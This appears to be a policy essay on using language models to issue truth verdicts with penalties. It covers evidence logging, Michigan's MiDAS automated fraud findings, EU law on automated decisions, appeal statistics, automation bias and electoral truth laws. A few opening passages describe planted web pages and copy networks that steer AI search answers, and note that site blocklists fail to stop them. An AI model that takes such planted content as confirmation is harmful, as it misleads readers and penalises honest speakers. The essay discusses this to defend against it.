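An operator can save a dated copy of every page the model received. Otherwise, whoever planted an article can delete it after the verdict, and the accused speaker can't show what misled the model. A page that went online after the complaint may exist only because of the complaint, so a person should look into its origin before it counts for either side. The operator should date each page by its first copy in an independent web archive, since the page's owner can change the printed date. However, Lu and Setiawan's model was noticeably less accurate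 without later evidence, so a strict date limit can make verdicts less accurate.

Diverse sources help only if they are independent. Five websites that copy one press release count as one source. The Pravda network is built from such copies, and software that counts websites will treat them as confirmation. The operator should trace each report to its origin and count the origins instead of the websites.

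Blocking known sites doesn't reliably keep false claims out of a model's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in one of 34 searches, down from 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claims hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, and the sample was too small to show an effect either way. One possible reason is that the same claims also circulate on unlisted sites, as NewsGuard had warned they would.

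A better check is to remove one publisher's documents at a time and rerun the case. If the verdict changes, it depends on that one publisher, and a person can then see whether the publisher is a court registry or a website registered last month. With twelve publishers this takes twelve extra runs, which is reasonable for any case that could cost someone a month's income.

Disclosure lets the accused do some of this work, but the links under an answer are not a full record. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web in a way that produced no citations, and Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. The operator should log every page the software fetched and give the log to both parties. A manipulator could also use the log to see which planted pages got through, so the operator may prefer not to publish it.

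The most useful safeguard is a rule against giving a verdict when the evidence is thin. A scheme could require at least two independent original sources that contradict the claim, neither controlled by a party to the case. Claude reported that everything it had found about Volnoye came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. Under this rule the software would give no verdict, and nobody could lose income for denying that the village had fallen.

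Accused speakers can try to exploit the rule by making good evidence look disputed, since a verdict of "conflicting reports" is enough to escape a penalty. Alyukov and colleagues found that about a third of the answers that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the claim presented those sites as one side of conflicting reports. The operator can limit this tactic by also applying the test for independent origins to the speaker's evidence, so that twenty planted articles count as one article by an interested party.

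Liars who invent something that nobody else has covered will still escape the penalty. The scheme can put a note under their posts saying that no independent source confirms the claim, which a model can establish much more reliably than whether the claim is false.

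## Notice, human review and appeals

A log of the evidence helps an accused speaker only if it arrives in time and someone who can change the verdict reads the speaker's reply. A fair procedure requires notice of the exact claim and the evidence against it, time to answer, a reviewer who can overturn the verdict, suspension of the penalty in the meantime, written reasons, and repair if the decision proves wrong. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan ran an automatic scheme that fell short on all six requirements. It is the best-documented precedent for designers because lawsuits exposed how it worked and state staff later rechecked tens of thousands of its findings.

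### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment benefits. It compared the weekly earnings that claimants reported with what employers had filed. If the two didn't match, it decided whether the claimant had lied to get money, so its verdict covered fault as well as truth.

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a suit brought by five people the state had accused of fraud, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the software worked. It first sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. If a person didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, it recorded that the person had knowingly deceived the agency. Some answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the person indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The court called the program "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".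 It followed logic trees, fixed chains of questions with set outcomes, and had no way to determine intent.

A fraud finding ended any current benefits. The agency then demanded the overpaid money back, with a penalty of two to four times that amount. It told Patti Jo Cahoo to repay $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the software sent a demand for payment and then intercepted the person's tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took the rest from their wages.

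Many of the mismatches arose because the agency averaged a quarter's wages over all its weeks. Suppose somebody earns 6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven weeks. Averaging gives 500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden 3,500. In May 2017 the State of Michigan (2017) reported that the agency had averaged wages in 72% of the findings it reversed in one group of cases.

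That August, the agency finished rechecking the cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the software alone and for cases that it had passed to an investigator:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share the agency reversed |
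|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

Many accounts, including Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), give the system's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases the software had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The later figures are better because they cover every penalized case that nobody appealed.

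The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in saying this, but if it is right, the software often found a real discrepancy and wrongly labelled it fraud. An AI fact-checker makes the same mistake if it treats a false sentence as proof that the author lied.

### From notice to reasons

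One claimant, whom Northern Express calls Martin, had a part-time job that paid every two weeks. Martin reported half of each payment as weekly income, while the employer reported Martin's actual weekly earnings. The figures didn't match, and the software classified the mismatch as fraud. Martin learned the details of the accusation only at the end of a case that lasted a year and a half. A notice with both sets of figures would have let Martin explain the mismatch at the start.

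The agency's older questionnaire included facts about the allegation and warned that silence would lead to a fraud finding. The new one left out both, although a consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to give people more information. FOX 17 (2016) reported that a 2016 state audit found the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. In a truth-verdict scheme, the notice should quote the speaker's own sentence, give the interpretation that was judged, and include the evidence on both sides. If software made the finding, the notice should disclose that.

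Notice also has to reach people. Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted its questionnaire to Cahoo's online account in May 2014. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires to an old address, which Mendyk had a duty to update. Both were partly at fault, but people who have finished with an agency stop reading its messages. A platform can do better by showing the notice when the speaker next logs in and starting the response period only when the speaker opens it.

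The time allowed to answer should depend on what evidence the speaker has to find. Ten days may be enough to produce a payslip, but a reporter who has to reach a former source or ask a court for a record may need a month. A late penalty works as well as an early one, so the operator loses little by waiting.

A reviewer must also be able to reach a different result. Michigan's staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they applied the same logic trees, so a person's involvement changed little. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each of the software's proposed decisions. Under its plan, however, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have made agreeing easier. Managers could instead check the same proportion of agreements and disagreements.

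Operators may also claim more human review than took place. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the court noted that the file marked each change of status "batch", the system's label for an automatic step. The changes came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A scheme should record when a reviewer opened the evidence and for how long, and let the accused see that record.

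Suspending a penalty during an appeal matters most when the appeal is slow. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman to pay $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency declared its finding void and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

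YouTube has a better arrangement for copyright claims. Its Content ID software compares uploaded videos with files that copyright owners have supplied, and an owner can claim the advertising revenue from a match. If the uploader disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds the money until the dispute ends. A platform could hold a creator's income in the same way after a "false" verdict. The creator would still have to wait, so a freelancer might need part of the money at once.

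The agency's written reasons were also poor. In one notice, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid. In another, with the same title and form number, it said that the person had misled it but gave no grounds. In a later opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. Carr reports that when lawyers challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. Good reasons respond to the speaker's answer and identify what would change the result. A language model can write fluent reasons for a verdict it reached in some other way, so the reviewer should write them.

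### Undoing the findings

In September 2015, a US Labor Department official told the agency's director that every fraud finding required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make such a finding. The director replied that staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. The agency had already switched off automatic findings in August, after employees warned that the software was finding fraud too often.

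Repair took much longer. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement under which the state stopped collecting money until staff had reviewed each case individually and sent a new notice. The agency then refunded $20.8 million. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), Democratic legislators complained that the sum left out late fees and court costs from the accusations. Some people had also lost their homes or gone bankrupt, which a refund doesn't reverse.

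Bauserman and others sued the state for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they had to sue within six months of the day the state first took their property, which defeated the claim of a third plaintiff, Karl Williams. In 2022 the court held, four to three, that people could recover damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy, while the third would have kept an older test and refused damages under it.

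The state settled that October for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, almost nine years after the suit began. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan, so they received at most $6,250 each on average. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost. But they were less than a tenth of the roughly 40,000 people the state had wrongly accused. Michigan Public (2022) noted that people qualified only if the state had first taken their money after a certain date.

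Michigan law now forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified. In March 2026, however, Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* reported that the state was using a tool built on Google's Vertex AI to read food-aid cases, and that this had revived worries about MiDAS.

### The law on automated decisions

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking a person's property without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said that how much process is due depends on three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because such cases depend mainly on doctors'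 written reports. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because people needed that money to live.

Courts weigh these factors without calculating, but a designer can assign numbers to them. Suppose a penalty costs a creator 9,000, 5% of flagged creators are innocent, and a review that costs 25 would clear four out of five of the innocent ones. Each review would prevent an expected loss of 360 (4% of 9,000), far more than it costs. If the penalty were a label that cost the creator only 50, the review would prevent an expected loss of 2, less than it costs.

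The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these principles to MiDAS twice. In the first ruling, summarised in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), it held that people had a clearly established right to a hearing before the agency ended their benefits and seized their tax refunds. In the second, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it found for two agency supervisors, holding that the state had offered the four remaining plaintiffs several protections before it took any benefits away. So the legality of an automated accusation can depend on whether people get a hearing before they lose money.

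These constitutional rules bind governments and generally don't apply to a company such as X. Government suppliers have less protection from constitutional claims. The district court let claims proceed against CSG and the software's developer, FAST Enterprises, because they had worked closely with the agency. A company that sells a fact-checking model to a ministry could face a similar claim.

#### When a score counts as the decision

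The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

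An operator might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each verdict. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so human involvement in the lending decision made no difference.

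Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The court's reasoning could extend to truth verdicts approved by the employee who clears 300 flags a day and almost never disagrees. The company that supplied the verdicts could then be responsible for the decision, even if the platform imposed the penalty. A court might treat a verdict on one sentence differently from a score for a person, but that distinction would be much harder to draw for Objection's Honor Index, which scores the journalist.

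Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure from the member states' first draft. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the ban with limited exemptions but would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A platform might then argue that its contracts with creators make automatic penalties necessary. Member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the European Parliament come next. The existing text applies until those talks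 finish.

#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post, reduces its reach or stops its author's payments to give the author a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule the post broke, whether software was involved and how to appeal. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide them by software alone. South Korea's new law requires a similar notice and also allows six months to object.

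If the complaint fails, the author can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the author pays little or nothing. The platform has to take part in good faith but does not have to follow the ruling. The Act also does not require a platform to suspend a penalty while a complaint is pending, so a creator can lose income before winning.

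### What appeal figures can hide

YouTube reported 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. Neither percentage measures the software's overall accuracy, because nobody checked the 718 million claims that went undisputed.

EU figures have the same limits. The European Commission has reported that users appealed about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly two years, and that platforms reversed about 30%. The outside dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who go to an outside body have already lost once and still think it worth continuing, so their cases are probably stronger than average. Some bodies also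 find for the user by default when the platform sends them nothing to review.

Appeals can leave most wrong verdicts in place. In the earlier example of a platform that checks a million posts, the checker wrongly flagged 49,000 true ones. If 5% of their authors appeal, that makes 2,450 appeals. If 60% of those succeed, the platform corrects 1,470 posts, or 3% of the wrongly flagged posts, and the other 47,530 authors keep their penalties.

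The reversal rate is just as uninformative. The table compares that checker with the much better one from the same example, which wrongly flagged 980 true posts. Both correctly flag 19,000 false posts. Suppose that wrongly flagged authors win 60% of their appeals, that rightly flagged authors never win, and that people trust the better scheme enough to appeal more often when it is wrong:

| | Poor checker | Good checker |
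|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 68,000 | 19,980 |
| Appeals by authors of true posts | 2,450 (5%) | 490 (50%) |
| Appeals by authors of false posts | 380 (2%) | 190 (1%) |
| Share of flags that authors appeal | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 52% | 43% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 72% | 5% |

Someone who saw only the appeal figures would think the two schemes were about equally good.

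In Michigan, people appealed only about 7% of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, with 4,955 resolved appeals against 62,784 cases that nobody appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8% of appeals. The errors extended beyond the appealed cases, since agency staff reversed 70% of the unappealed cases they rechecked.

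The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Mathews*. The reversal rate for disability decisions was 58.6% or 3.3%, depending on which cases one counted. The Court remarked that "bare statistics" rarely measure a procedure's fairness well.

People often have good reasons not to appeal. An appeal is worth making if the chance of success times the amount at stake exceeds the value of the time it takes. If an error loses an author $10, an appeal has a 60% chance of success, and writing it takes an hour that the author values at $20, the author will let the error stand. Ten thousand such errors would cost authors $100,000 without producing one appeal. Other people never see the notice, or fear that a complaint will draw attention to their account. There is little research on this for AI decisions. Gabani (2026) reviewed 49 works in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety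 Workflows* and named appeals and procedural justice among the three least developed areas.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

Appeals and reviews correct an error only if the reviewer is willing to contradict the software. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid were more likely than the others to miss events it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be reliable.

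Experience only partly protects reviewers from following a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers got about 20% right and very experienced ones about 45%. Mammograms are harder to judge than many factual claims, but reviewers of borderline claims face a similar temptation to trust the suggestion.

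The evidence that people defer to machines in particular is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, in which participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. This suggests that reviewers may defer to any advice they receive before they have formed a view. If so, replacing the model with a human first checker wouldn't make the second check independent.

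Blind review deals with this directly. The reviewer sees the claim and the evidence but not the verdict, decides, and only then compares. But if every case in the queue is there because software flagged it, the reviewer already knows the verdict, so the operator has to mix in posts that the software passed, perhaps one for every flagged post. At ten minutes each, reviewing 68,000 flagged posts and as many others would take about 22,700 hours a month, or the work of some 140 people. Blind review is therefore not feasible for labels, but it is for the few hundred cases that carry a heavy penalty. Reviewing only the cases on which a model is least sure would take less time. But Hu found that the benefit varied a lot between models, and reviewers would never see the verdicts that a model got wrong with confidence.

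Random audits cost much less and reveal more about the scheme. Suppose the operator draws 400 flagged cases that nobody appealed and has people recheck them blind. If 280 are wrong, the estimated error rate for such cases is 70%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, the rechecks take 133 hours. Michigan could have learned in the first months of MiDAS what it established only in 2017. An audit corrects only the cases it draws, so the operator should also look for a common cause. Once staff saw that averaging wages caused most reversals, they could have reopened every case that relied on it without waiting for appeals. The operator of a truth-verdict scheme can do the same when several errors trace back to one bad source or misread phrase.

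Compensation gives the operator a reason to look for wrong penalties. If a wrong penalty costs each of the 49,000 authors 100, the total harm is 4.9 million. An operator that repays only those who win an appeal pays 147,000, or 3% of the total, and saves money whenever it makes appealing harder. It should instead use the audit to estimate how many people it has wronged, then find and repay them. Repayment should include the cost of responding to the verdict, since even a speaker who wins can lose money.

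The operator shouldn't keep the penalties. A legislative analysis cited by MIRS News Service found that the Michigan agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Nobody has shown that this money influenced how the agency ran MiDAS, but every wrong finding that went unappealed added to the fund. A platform that keeps a creator's withheld income has the same conflict of interest, which it can remove by giving the money to an independent charity.

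## Choosing what may follow from a verdict

Blind review and a full hearing cost too much to use on every flagged post. Whether a consequence needs them depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do and whether anyone could undo it. The table lists consequences roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | What remains after a wrong verdict | How sure to be that the claim is false | Who decides | How the speaker contests it |
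|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | Almost nothing once the note is gone | No finding needed, but the added fact must be right | Software, with spot checks by people | Asks for a correction |
| Right of reply | An unnecessary reply | No finding needed | The person whom the post names | Objects to an abusive reply |
| Label such as "False" | Readers who never see the label come off | 80% | Tested software, with monthly audits | Objects, and a person answers within days |
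| Reduced reach | An audience that won't come back | 90% | Software for a day or two, then a person | Objects, and the limit lapses if nobody answers |
| Lost income from a post | Little, if the operator repays it with costs | 95% | Two people, separately | Appeals while the operator holds the money |
| Account suspension | Months of lost work | 95%, plus proof that the speaker knew | People who have heard the speaker | Appeals before it starts |
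| Damages | Legal costs and years of worry | At least the civil standard, plus fault and usually harm | A court | Appeals to a higher court |
| Fine | Legal costs and a damaged name | Beyond reasonable doubt, if the offence is criminal | A court | Appeals to a higher court |
| Disqualification | An election that nobody can rerun as it was | Beyond reasonable doubt, including knowledge | A court | Appeals before anyone else takes the seat |

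The percentages come from the earlier threshold, H / (H + B), using harm-to-benefit ratios of four for a label, nine for reduced reach and nineteen for lost income. These ratios are judgments, and another designer may reasonably choose different ones.

The same checker can be good enough for one consequence and not for another. Suppose it catches 95% of false posts. To make enough of its accusations correct, it must also get this share of true posts right:

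| Accusations that must be correct | If 2% of checked posts are false | If 30% are false, as among reported posts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (label) | 99.5% | 90% |
| 90% (reduced reach) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| 95% (lost income) | 99.9% | 98% |

A checker that is right on 95% of true posts could label reported posts, but it should not reduce their reach or label posts in general.

Reduced reach is a milder penalty than lost income, but it is harder to reverse. An operator can hold a creator's money for a month and then pay it out, but it can't give a reporter back the readers who would have seen a story on the day it mattered.

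Adding context or granting a right of reply avoids the problem because neither requires a finding that the speaker was wrong. With a right of reply, Michael Sackler could have attached an answer to the "identity makeover" quotation, and nobody would have had to rule on Sackler's motives. Limiting each named person to one reply, no longer than the passage it answers, would stop a wealthy complainant from burying an article in replies. Singapore's correction notices look similar, but a minister issues them and refusing to comply carries a fine.

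### Election advertising in South Australia

*Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (Meese and Tan, 2026) cites research finding that more than half the world's countries now have laws against false or malicious information online. South Australia's law on election advertising, which has operated for 40 years, is unusual because it covers factual claims about policy. An advertiser breaks the law by presenting something as fact when it is both inaccurate and misleading in a way that matters. The law exempts opinions and predictions.

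South Australia's electoral commissioner judges complaints on the balance of probabilities and can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement or publish a retraction. Only a court can enforce the request or impose a fine. The state's Electoral Commission gives the maximum fine as $5,000 for a person and $25,000 for an organisation.

In 2022 the Labor Party advertised that "ramping", the time ambulances spend waiting outside hospitals, was "worse than ever". Farrell (2026), in *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?*, reports that this was false because ambulances had waited 1,522 hours in February 2022, 47% less than in October 2021. The commissioner told Labor to withdraw and retract the advertisement. Software with access to both figures could have found the same error in seconds.

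Most complaints were weaker. The commission considered 117 allegations of misleading advertising at that election, according to the Electoral Commission of South Australia's *After the election*. It found no breach in 83 and had too little evidence to assess ten. It requested nine retractions, asked advertisers to stop publishing in 11 cases, settled the other four with a warning or another remedy, and referred nobody for prosecution.

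About one complaint in five led to action. Suppose an AI had replaced the commissioner and had correctly judged 95% of the 24 advertisements that needed action and 95% of the other 93. Over a campaign of about four weeks, it would have caught about 23 and wrongly accused about five, so about one accusation in six would have been wrong.

The human process was slow, however. The commission aims to resolve most complaints within five business days but usually missed that target in 2022. It can't investigate much itself, so complainants have to supply the evidence, and some didn't even explain what was misleading. The commission also has to hear the advertiser, and several advertisers argued over the wording of a retraction, sometimes delaying the retraction for days. An AI could reject incomplete forms and find published figures, but it could not shorten arguments with advertisers.

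Ng's *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* (2025) draws on 34 interviews, mostly with politicians, party officials and electoral commissioners. South Australian parties now check each advertisement against evidence before they publish it. One party said it had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping material because of a single word or sentence. Former premier Jay Weatherill said that a party loses a day of a short campaign when a finding goes against it. Mike Rann, another former premier, also named embarrassment as a deterrent in the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising report Interview Summaries* (2024).

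That publicity also lets parties use complaints to attack their opponents. In 2018 and 2022, parties filed many complaints to tie up their opponents and then showed the commissioner's letters on television.

All the South Australians Ng interviewed said the law had no chilling effect. This is good evidence that it doesn't silence large parties, which have lawyers to check their wording. It is weaker evidence about a residents' group with no lawyer, and a party that pulps leaflets over one word may sometimes be discarding a true statement.

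Supporters and critics also disagree about the workload. In *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (The New Daily, 2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for such laws, writes that the laws need only a handful of staff. Farrell reports that former commissioners spent almost all their time on these complaints, and that the current one planned to double the number of investigators for 2026. Both can be true, since even a small team takes up the attention of the commissioner, who also runs the election. In the last week of the 2026 campaign, Farrell knew of no reported retraction or objection.

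The Australian Capital Territory adopted a similar law and first used it in 2024. An independent group complained three and a half weeks before the vote and received a ruling a day or two before it, which left no time to dispute the result. The president of the Canberra Liberals objected that a misleading Labor advertisement had run on television during a football final while the retraction appeared on social media. Elections ACT warns in *Frequently asked questions* that due process may keep some complaints open past polling day. According to its *Misleading electoral advertising*, the commissioner can ask the Supreme Court for an order if an advertiser refuses a request. A court that later convicts the advertiser must consider how the advertiser responded to the request.

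New South Wales has not passed a similar law against misleading political ads. More than 31,500 people signed a petition for one, but neither major party committed to it when parliament debated the petition, The Point reported in *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026).

### Wales and the duty to ban electoral lies

Since June 27, 2026, the *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* has required Welsh ministers to prohibit false or misleading statements of fact made to affect who wins a seat in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The prohibition does not exist yet, and ministers still have to choose whether it covers misleading statements or only false ones, whose statements it covers, whether the speaker must have known the statement was false or misleading, and whether a breach is a crime.

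In *When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable*, Barajas-Servin (2026) expects the order before the 2030 election. The Senedd must approve it, and the governing party, Plaid Cymru, holds only 43 of 96 seats. Reform UK, the main opposition, cast the only vote against the original bill.

The Senedd's standards committee had asked for an offence limited to deliberately deceptive statements, Local Government Lawyer reported in *Deliberate deception should be offence for Senedd politicians and election candidates*. The Act allows ministers to create a much broader offence, but Canada's experience suggests they shouldn't. In 2018, its parliament removed "knowingly" from a law on false claims about candidates. An Ontario court struck the provision down because a speaker could break it by mistake, and parliament put the knowledge requirement back.

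Barajas-Servin proposes starting with three narrow targets: falsehoods about how to vote, demonstrably false claims in campaign material, and synthetic impersonation of a candidate. Software is most useful for the first, because it can compare a polling date with the official record. For an impersonation, someone has to establish what the candidate really said, and the candidate has a stake in the answer. A British law already bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and a court unseated the MP Phil Woolas under it in 2010.

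Wales treats sitting members differently. In 2024 the government promised to disqualify politicians whom "an independent judicial process" found guilty of deception. Cambrian News reported in *Welsh ministers row back on promise to ban lying politicians* that the bill instead let a Senedd committee recommend a recall poll, in which voters decide whether the member stays. Letting voters make the final decision suits a penalty this severe, but members of rival parties control the recommendation. The rules for these polls are unfinished, and nobody can hold one yet. Marshall (2026) explains in *New Senedd recall provisions come into force* that the provisions that took effect on November 1 only prepare the system.

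### What notes and corrections achieve

According to CJR, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that posts on X received fewer reposts and likes once they carried a visible Community Note. Martin Saveski, who worked on the study, said notes reduce engagement more when they arrive sooner.

AI has not made corrections arrive much sooner. Purnell found that the median wait for the raters' first decision was 6.0 hours for notes written by AI and 6.3 hours for notes written by people. The average wait is probably much longer, because some notes wait for days. Raters cause most of this delay, so an operator that wants faster corrections should recruit more raters before it adds more AI writers.

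Notes seem to do less to change authors. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), the study that used GPT-5.4 mini to score claims, gives its main result in its title. An effect may still exist, but the result suggests that nobody should rely on notes to reform habitual deceivers. It isn't clear evidence for penalties either, because noted posts have earned no revenue on X since October 2023 and some corrected authors would have lost money too.

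Even a verdict with no penalty can affect what readers believe, as He, Horne and Nevo's chatbot experiments showed. A wrong label can so damage an honest speaker, which is why the first table includes testing and audit requirements even for labels.

None of this evidence compares the same correction with and without a penalty. South Australia comes closest, because parties there change their advertising although prosecutions are rare. But its politicians face voters within weeks, so the result may not apply to anonymous hoax pages. X could run the comparison by letting a random half of noted posts keep their revenue for three months, then counting how many misleading posts each group of authors published afterwards.

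### The case for penalties

The case for penalties starts with people who lose nothing when they are corrected. A page that sells hoaxes has no reputation to protect. A private person whom a post falsely calls a murderer usually can't pay for years of litigation, and even Kai Spears waited more than three years for a jury's verdict. In an election, a careful ruling may come after most people have seen the lie. The Canberra Liberals' president told Ng that the benefit of running a misleading advertisement can outweigh the harm of retracting it. A Labor official added that a rich party may not mind a fine of a few thousand dollars.

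The argument about hoax pages is the most convincing, because their owners post for money and cutting off payments removes their reason to post. Evidence that this works is thin, because Meta restored payments to most of the Bosnian accounts it restricted. An automatic penalty is also unnecessary, since researchers found only 290 Bosnian pages with ten or more fact-checks, and people could review that many by hand before cutting off any payments.

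Penalties do much less for victims. A fine goes to the state, and a platform that withholds a hoaxer's income pays none of it to the person named in the hoax. That person needs a prompt correction and a cheap way to claim compensation, such as a small tribunal or legal aid. Objection offered its customers only a verdict and a mark against a journalist.

When a ruling will take a long time, a regulator can publish a correction quickly and decide on the penalty later. A commissioner could attach a provisional note with both sides' figures to a disputed advertisement on the first day, then decide about punishment after the vote. Rushing the final decision can lead to mistakes even when people make it. Australia's federal electoral commission ruled that one group's election-eve phone calls had broken the law and later reversed itself, as The Canberra Times reported in *Electoral commission backflips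 on Advance Australia election eve calls*.

### Withholding campaign money: a worked example

Ng's recommended sanctions for misleading advertising include the loss of public funding, so the following invented proposal is plausible. A state repays each candidate 60,000 of campaign costs after the election. Its electoral body wants a language model to judge 100 statements by each of 200 candidates, taken from advertisements, speeches and posts. Anyone with three "false" verdicts would get no repayment.

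Many of the statements, such as "the governor has wrecked our schools" or a promise to cut taxes, would be unsuitable for a verdict. To estimate how many, two people could review 200 randomly chosen statements and count those for which neither can name evidence that would prove them false. The body should limit the scheme to factual statements in authorised advertisements, as South Australia does, and extend it to cover false voting information and faked recordings.

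Penalties can also fall mostly on honest candidates, even when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose it marks 2% of true statements false, and its errors are independent. A candidate who makes 100 true statements will get three or more "false" verdicts 32% of the time. If 180 of the 200 candidates are entirely honest, about 58 of them lose their funding. If the other 20 each make ten false statements and the model catches 90% of those, all 20 lose theirs too. About three quarters of the candidates who lose their funding are then honest.

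The scheme would also penalize candidates for saying more. If the body checked everything candidates said, an honest candidate who made 300 factual statements would lose the money 94% of the time, and one who made 20 would lose it less than 1% of the time. This shows up in the data as a number of "false" verdicts that rises with the number of statements a candidate makes, while the share of false verdicts stays about the same.

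If the body raises the limit from three verdicts to eight, it should also group verdicts by claim and count each claim once. If candidates never repeated a claim, only about one honest candidate in a thousand would reach the higher limit, and 98% of the dishonest ones still would. But a candidate may use the same true statistic in every speech, and if the model wrongly rejects it, that one error can produce all eight verdicts.

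Honest candidates would adapt before the body found these errors. Under the original limit, a candidate who makes 50 factual statements instead of 100 cuts the risk from 32% to 8%, which raises expected funding by about 14,700. Under the chilling-effect formula, candidates would use fewer facts and more slogans. Researchers could test this by counting the figures and named facts in advertisements before and after the scheme starts, and comparing the counts with those from a neighbouring state.

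The rest of the sequence adds further problems:

| Weak point | How the proposal fails | What shows up in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline claims | Rivals search for the one verdict that would cost a candidate the money | Complaints cluster on candidates who are one verdict short | Judge a random sample of each candidate's advertisements |
| Control of the model | Ministers can influence the body's budget, and the model checks critics against ministries' own figures | The model wrongly flags more true claims by challengers than by incumbents | Matched-pair audits; a panel outside the government's control |
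| Evidence | Planted pages dominate the search on a local race that no reporter covers | Verdicts change when one publisher's pages are removed | No verdict without two independent sources |
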